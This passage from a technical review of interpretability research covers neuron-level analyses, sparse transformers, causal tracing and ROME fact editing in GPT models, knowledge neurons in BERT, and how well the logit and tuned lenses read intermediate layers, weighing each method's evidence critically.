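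Later studies support the existence of this group. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them raised the loss, disproportionately in the first layer. The first-layer result is weak evidence that these neurons are special, however, because Lad and colleagues found that damage to that layer is unusually harmful in general. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that recurring neurons are more numerous and more selective in larger models but make up a smaller share of all neurons.

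### Several explanations for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, a single short description will leave some of them out. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a broad description, split it into separate conditions, and group the similar ones. It then revises one explanation from each group up to five times, using the explanation's correlation with the neuron's real activations as feedback.

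One study tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about five explanations each on average, compared with just over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the explanations raised their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. Final scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and from 0.55 to 0.66 in the other two models. Scores fell steadily with depth only in Gemma. In Llama, they were 0.51 at layer 5, 0.39 at layer 10 and 0.52 at layer 20.

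The number of explanations a neuron receives is an unreliable count of its meanings. One Llama neuron received three: the word "Rolla", towns associated with notable institutions, and names of towns anywhere. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each explanation covers the one before it. An older method's single description, based on names of American cities that often appear with their universities, may fit the neuron better. Another neuron received separate explanations for faulty code and unfinished code. *NeuronScope* offers more detailed explanations, but its main comparison is with a version of itself without the revision step, so it provides limited evidence that several explanations are better than one.

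### Training neurons to specialise

Another approach is to build a model whose neurons are easier to explain. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small five-layer models on children's stories. Their sparse version keeps only the $K$ most active neurons in each MLP at each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\right)$$

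The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight can be active at once. For each of 100 random neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly, then used it to guess which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of the new examples did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
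|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, similar loss to the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone improved the score only a little, so most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons are active. But the active examples were sampled in proportion to their strength, so this test also favours descriptions of strong activations. An untrained sparse transformer would be a useful further control, since Heap and colleagues obtained high scores from SAEs trained on random networks.

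Interventions provide some evidence beyond the scores. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to retain 95% of the probability of "eat". Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to retain at least 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12.

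Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, which shows how compression can produce polysemantic neurons.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach a similar loss. Within the range tested, lowering the limit on active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. It is unknown whether the trade-off between sparsity and width, or the improvement in interpretability, would be similar in a large model trained on general text.

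### Neurons that work in groups

Ordinary dense models may also have interpretable neurons that researchers miss when they test neurons one at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. By the paper's measure, circuits of neurons were as compact as circuits of SAE features.

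In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without choosing a task first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential together. They then tested the groups on new prompts.

One group consists of six neurons, spread over six layers from 2 to 14 (counted from 0), that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The researchers also tried keeping only these six neurons and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removing the rest of the MLP neurons in those six layers.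 This left 10 of 86,016 neurons, and the median divergence was 0.053.

They examined the individual neurons on 100 prompts, again with the other MLP neurons in those layers removed. On its own, the strongest neuron, in layer 14, reduced the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing any one of the six neurons while keeping the other five made almost no difference. This kind of redundancy could be one reason why Huang and colleagues found no task that depended on a single neuron. Not every group is this redundant, though. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

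Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. To pass, a group had to account for the MLP contribution of at least one layer, not the whole prediction. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that did this for 12 or more layers. The other prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, so they could not detect groups whose members act at different positions.

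## Whether facts are stored in middle-layer MLPs

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" learned that fact in training, so its weights must encode it. A common view is that MLPs in the middle layers store such facts. This view combines three claims that need different evidence: that MLPs supply facts about a subject at the last token of its name, that particular neurons hold particular facts, and that each fact sits in a layer that researchers can find and edit.

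### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model on the same sentence three times to look for the internal states that carry a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the Space Needle sentence in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

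1. In the normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with its value from the normal run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The result for each restored state is its indirect effect:

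$$\text{indirect effect} = p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.40, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the fact can be recovered.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 (counting from 1) recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing its answer there.

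"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested whether the MLPs help compute the prediction or only pass information along. While restoring a state, the experiment held the MLPs at the subject's last token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, so it normally helps because later MLPs process those states. Holding attention fixed in the same way produced no similar result.

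Tracing locates facts less precisely than a layer number suggests, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. "Middle" is also a loose description, because layer 15 of 48 and layer 6 of 28, the usual place to edit GPT-J, are both in the first third of their networks.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts in a model by altering the weights of a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$. The key is the neurons' activations at the subject's last token.

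To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a new value $v_*$. The key is the neurons' average activation on the subject's name after a set of short random openings. The value comes from a search for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

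where $C$ summarises how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0.1 for another subject, that subject gets a tenth of the change. An edit should therefore have little effect on subjects whose keys are very different from the edited subject's.

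The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts. In the first two columns, the model succeeds if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the last column, it succeeds if it still gives the old answer the higher probability for similar subjects, for which the old answer is still correct.

| Model | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
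| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned in one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Edited with ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at the 18th layer, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues saw this as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts. But $v_*$ can be any output that makes the model predict "Paris". A successful edit shows that the layer can override the old answer, "Seattle", but that answer could still have come from other layers.

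*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that researchers can identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the update. An inserted fact therefore has a location they can find, but a fact learned in ordinary training may not.

### Neurons for particular facts

The evidence for knowledge neurons comes from a different kind of model and a different position in the sentence. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, which fills in blanks and can attend to words on both sides of them. Its base version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron at the blank:

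$$\text{score} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set that activation to $w$. They kept neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

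Some of this follows from the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the experiment doesn't show that four neurons are enough to hold a fact. The integral for a neuron, calculated exactly, equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the effect of setting that neuron to zero, so suppressing the selected neurons largely repeats the test that selected them.

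Text from web searches provided a more independent check. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on passages chosen only for containing the subject. The neurons therefore respond to more than the subject's name. But because they are active at the blank and are so close to the output, they may be helping to produce the word "Dublin" rather than storing a fact about Ireland.

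Editing facts through these neurons was much less successful. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and added a multiple of the new answer's embedding. This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 XL, the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one rose only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

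Which neurons appear to store a fact also depends on how researchers phrase the question. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts have no fixed set of neurons, and proposed that the neurons correspond to the query instead of the fact. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work in which separate subsets of neurons could each express the same fact. Shilov and colleagues found similar redundancy in one of their neuron groups.

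Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found a neuron in layer 9 (counted from 0) for the plural words "these" and "those", and one in layer 10 for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to.

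These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and the search found similarly few of them. But suppressing them changed BERT's choice of the grammatical form in at most 5.2% of test sentences. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Finding grammar neurons doesn't rule out neurons for facts, but it does show that a successful search for such neurons is not evidence of a special store for facts. The claim that a few neurons hold each fact has failed as a general account, though small sets of neurons can make a particular answer more or less likely.

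### Choosing which layer to edit

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best in that layer. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it separately at nine layers ranging from 1 to 28.

They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an increase from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. They then tested how well different kinds of information predicted these scores.

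| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Editing methods usually intervene successfully in layers 4–9, but tracing placed many facts outside those layers.

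The 94.7% figure may exaggerate how much the exact layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance may come from poor results at that one layer. The near-perfect scores at the other layers also leave little variation for tracing to explain.

This ceiling is probably not the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures and editing methods. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results never raised this by more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles tracing.

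Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, which may not be where editing the weights best alters the answer. The two places can differ because the residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

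Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. Lad and colleagues' finding that models tolerate swapping neighbouring middle layers makes this more plausible. But Hase and colleagues see a difficulty, because rearranging layers arbitrarily does serious damage and later layers depend on getting the right input.

Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. But editing a fact doesn't require tracing it first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ways of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a default layer without tracing.

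### How far an edit reaches

An edit may change a model's answer to one prompt without changing the other answers that should follow from it. Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits carry over to synonyms and reversed relations. If an edit changes a philosopher's field to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. If an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada.

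| Model | Test | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Synonyms | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Reversed "capital of" | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Reversed "capital" | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | Synonyms | 100% | 58.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Reversed "capital of" | 100% | 33.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Reversed "capital" | 100% | 33.6% |

ROME's formula helps explain these failures. An edit to "Canada" changes the value that the MLP returns for Canada's key, but a prompt beginning with "Rome" produces a different key. Similarly, when Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

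The reversal test is weaker evidence against localised storage than it appears. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction, and suggested that models store the two directions separately. In the example, the edit also did not target the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so "Italy" is still a reasonable completion of "Rome is the capital of". The synonym results are harder to explain away, because someone whose field is linguistics is a linguist.

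Edits can also affect facts they should leave alone. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 artificial entities arranged in rings. Each entity was related to its neighbours up to four steps away in either direction, and the model's internal vectors also formed rings. Editing one relation with ROME distorted the vectors of other entities, sometimes destroying the ring completely. The damage increased with the distance between an entity's old neighbour and its new one.

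Editing facts about the days of the week produced similar distortion in pretrained Llama models and in Mamba, which uses a different architecture, possibly because related entities have similar keys, so a change meant for one also affects the others. These results show that editing one matrix can change more than the intended fact, but they don't establish where the original facts were stored.

The claim about layers has therefore narrowed. Researchers can often change a model's answer by editing one early or middle MLP. But causal tracing hasn't identified the best layer to edit for a given fact, and the edit may leave closely related statements unchanged.

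### Recall at the subject's last token

These problems with editing do little to weaken the claim that MLPs supply facts at the subject's last token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this claim without adding noise or changing weights. They ran GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the prompt's last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers.

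Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about what is being asked therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

To see what information about the subject the vector at its last token contained, Geva and colleagues multiplied that vector by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In later layers, close to half of these were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. They also set attention or MLP outputs to zero over ten layers at a time and found that early MLPs were the main source of the added information.

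The measure counts associations, which are not always facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Attention heads may also store some facts. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads extracted the answer from the subject's vector, and the weights of these heads often contained a mapping from subjects to answers.

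In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda gives a similar account of how "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" leads to "basketball". At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". MLPs use this combination as a key to retrieve much of what the model knows about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The model hasn't yet seen "plays the sport of", so it retrieves many facts at once and selects the relevant one later. Nanda uses this example to argue that models have a kind of working memory for concepts.

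His account summarises earlier research and does not test recall itself. Google DeepMind's study of facts about athletes suggests that several MLPs retrieve these facts together, and that individual neurons do not simply look them up.

Meng and colleagues reported that causal traces, averaged across facts, show a separation between early MLPs and late attention. Niu and colleagues also object that many traces of individual facts did not show this separation, and neither did traces of grammatical agreement.

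With that exception, the claim has held for short prompts about named subjects in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Several MLPs, many of them before the middle layers, add information about the subject at the subject's last token, and later attention heads use that information to produce the answer.

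## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Lenses translate a residual-stream vector at some layer into vocabulary tokens. Researchers use them to see how a prediction forms from layer to layer, so they can mistake a fault in the translation for a fact about the model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a direct readout, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Geva and colleagues used it to find "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" in the vector for Sukarno, and researchers also use it on SAE features.

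### Skipping the remaining layers

Let $h_\ell$ be the vector on entry to layer $\ell$, and let $F_k$ be what layer $k$ adds to it. The model's final logits are

$$W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k\ge\ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

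In GPT-2 XL, the readouts usually improved with depth. The earliest ones were often nonsense, such as "Garland". Later ones were words of roughly the right kind, followed by better candidates. After "an aut" in a passage about GPT-3, for example, the top token was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". In most cases, the eventual prediction ranked high by the middle layers. But when a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the word "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers, even though the model could have copied it from the previous sentence. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in a vector.

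The logit lens is not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish until the end. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Second, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so its first and last vectors represent tokens in the same way.

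The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on some other models. GPT-Neo, a family of open models, also adds each layer's output to a residual stream, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from it. Keeping the last layer in the calculation helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B with no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-2 the readouts almost never resembled the input, so the same formula can extract different kinds of information from different models.

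Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two assumptions. First, the logit lens leaves out the later layers, which assumes that zero can reasonably replace what they add. If those layers always add roughly the same vector, the unembedding matrix is adapted to receiving that vector, which intermediate vectors lack. Second, the logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. In Pythia-12B, however, the pattern of variation among the vectors changes gradually with depth, and layer 4 introduces two coordinates with far larger variance than the rest.

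The logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the real outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, measured the same way, is only 0.0068 bits.

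The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested the logit lens on a 743-billion-parameter language model with an adapter that feeds it images. The lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In pictures of a cat with no dog, it scored "dog" above "cat" on the parts of the image showing the cat until about layer 45. The lens did better in the late layers of three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

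### A lens trained to match the output

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects both assumptions. A learned constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

With $A_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $b_\ell$ set to zero, this is the logit lens. Training starts from the identity and leaves the model itself alone. It adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to minimise

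$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}}\right)\right]$$

the average divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's readout. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on eight GPUs.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token. Belrose and colleagues argue that this doesn't train the lens to learn information the model lacks. It does, however, train the lens to predict what later layers will do.

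The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it removed most of the logit lens's bias toward particular tokens.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's internal vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the part of a vector that most affected the lens with the corresponding part from another text. The predictions of the lens and the model tended to shift in similar ways. The match was somewhat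 closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, but it was weaker in earlier layers for both.

These are good tests of what the lens takes from the vector, but they are little help in measuring how much of a readout comes from $b_\ell$, because that term is the same whatever the vector contains.

Belrose and colleagues also put the readouts to practical use by trying to detect an instruction to print a wrong answer. They added the instruction to the prompts of nine multiple-choice tasks and tracked how the answers' probabilities changed across the layers of Pythia-12B. With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, and it was better than with the logit lens on most tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the vector at one middle layer was, did about as well overall, losing to the tuned lens on one task and beating it on two. The tuned lens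 therefore preserves a useful signal, though the experiment doesn't show that translating the vectors into tokens was necessary to find it.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested both lenses on GPT-2 small with 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. Accuracy here is how often the lens's top token matches the next token in the text. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Vector read | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference (points) |
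|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| After layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| After layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| After layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| After layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| After layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| After layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| After layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

At layer 0, the tuned lens is right three times as often as the logit lens, and at layer 6, nearly twice as often. After layer 11, no layers remain for the logit lens to skip or the tuned lens to correct for, so both give the model's actual prediction.

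Under both lenses, accuracy rises fastest in layers 7 to 9, by roughly 5 to 7 points per layer. Over the last two layers, it rises by 9.5 points under the logit lens but only 4.1 under the tuned lens. More than half of the late improvement under the logit lens may therefore come from layers converting existing information into the output's format. A researcher using only the logit lens could mistake that conversion for new computation.

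The tuned lens ranked the correct token first in at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final prediction was correct for only 39%. For about 8% of tokens, a correct readout appeared and later layers replaced it. Readouts are often common words and will sometimes be correct by chance, so this gap doesn't show that the model computed the answer and then lost it.

The model can predict some tokens after very few layers. In one of Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0. In another, the correct completion of a phrase about the speed of light is "second", which becomes the top prediction only at layer 11. All of these results are for one small GPT-2 model. The logit lens works comparatively well on the GPT-2 family, so the gap between the lenses could be larger in other models.

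### Frequent words in the first layers

A higher score in early layers doesn't show what the tuned lens is reading there. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) applied the lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these early readouts.

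Gupta and colleagues interpret this as "guess-then-refine". They think early layers have little information about the context, so they promote common words, and deeper layers replace these with words that fit. The common words could instead come from the lens, so the researchers ran two checks to rule this out.

They first averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the tuned lens at each layer with the model's final output. The averages matched, so they concluded that the lens does not give common tokens extra probability. But a lens that ignored the text entirely could pass this check. Suppose it had to give the same distribution $q$ for every text. If $p_x$ is the model's final prediction for text $x$, and $\bar p$ is the average of those predictions, the training loss is

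$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(p_x\|q)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(p_x\|\bar p)\right] + D_{KL}(\bar p\|q)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. The best constant readout is therefore the final layer's average prediction, which always ranks a very common token first.

For the second check they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which gave "the" about as much influence as a much rarer word. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is reasonable evidence that "the" doesn't dominate merely because of its weight in the loss. However, the retrained lens still includes the constant $b_\ell$, and training still favors a constant that promotes other common words. If their unembedding vectors resemble that of "the", the same constant would promote "the"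 as well.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that every layer's lens is trained with the same loss, so an artefact of the loss should appear at all depths, not just in early layers. But a lens relies less on a constant guess once the vector contains something it can decode, so this kind of artefact would fade with depth, as the common words do.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the constant $b_\ell$ directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that Nanda reviewed. They compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. Each lens effectively assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. From layers 0 to 33, the tuned lens's directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the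 top token. When the researchers removed $b_\ell$, the divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero.

In this part of the network, $A_\ell$ did almost nothing, and the constant supplied the tuned lens's whole advantage in predicting the output. The Anthropic team concludes that the lens "is ignoring the input", which is slightly too strong because $h_\ell$ is still in the formula and can affect the readout. The test shows that the tuned lens extracts almost nothing from $h_\ell$ that the logit lens doesn't also extract. But the logit lens gives mostly noise at these depths, so the two claims differ little in practice.

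The two sets of results are compatible, but their interpretations conflict. Gupta and colleagues tested whether common words dominate because the loss gives them too much weight, while the Anthropic team tested which part of the lens improves the prediction. A constant could improve the prediction as the Anthropic team describes and still pass both of the earlier checks. Gupta and colleagues say the common words reflect information in the early vectors, but their checks don't establish that.

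The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't prove that the same thing happens in the four open models. Lenses can also differ in how well they are trained. In the original recipe, $A_\ell$ starts as the identity. If it stays close to the identity after training, the vector may have nothing more for a linear lens to extract, or the lens may not have been trained well enough to extract it.

Balogh's figures suggest that the readout does depend on the input in GPT-2 small. Always choosing "the" would be right about 4–5% of the time, since that word makes up 4–5% of tokens in Wikipedia. The tuned lens does no better than this on the token embedding, at 3.5%, but it reaches 9.0% after layer 0, which a constant readout could not do. It is still unclear whether $A_\ell$ contributes, since a constant preference for common words combined with the weak signal in the logit lens might also reach 9.0%.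 In Pythia-6.9B, almost a quarter of first-layer readouts fall outside the ten most common tokens, so the readout isn't completely constant there either.

Removing $b_\ell$ from the lenses for the open models would settle the question directly. Another test would be to feed the lens an early vector from an unrelated text. If the lens still produced the same common words, they would almost certainly not be guesses based on the original text.

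Gupta and colleagues also report that when the final prediction of Pythia-6.9B or Llama3-8B is a determiner, such as "the", that token first ranks top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so at about layer 20. They conclude that easier words need less depth. But a lens that defaults to common words would produce some of this difference anyway, because its early output would match the final prediction whenever that prediction was "the".

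Their results on later layers have better support. When Pythia-6.9B answers a multiple-choice question, the tuned lens ranks the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) highest by about the middle of the network, before the model settles on one. The researchers tested this without a lens by taking a vector from a prompt that called for "positive" or "negative" and patching it into a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched a later one, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models (all but Llama3-8B), the switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated. This supports what the lens shows about when the possible answers become fixed, but it does not test the result about common words in the first layers.

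The claim that early layers guess frequent words has therefore not been established. Early layers may also be hard to read with any lens of this type. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that even the best-fitted linear map cannot reproduce the nonlinear part of what later layers do, and that the resulting errors grow with the number of layers between the vector and the output.

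### Answers in place of intermediate steps

In the middle layers, the tuned lens does extract information from the vector, but it has a different fault. It tends to show the model's final answer and obscure the steps that lead to it.

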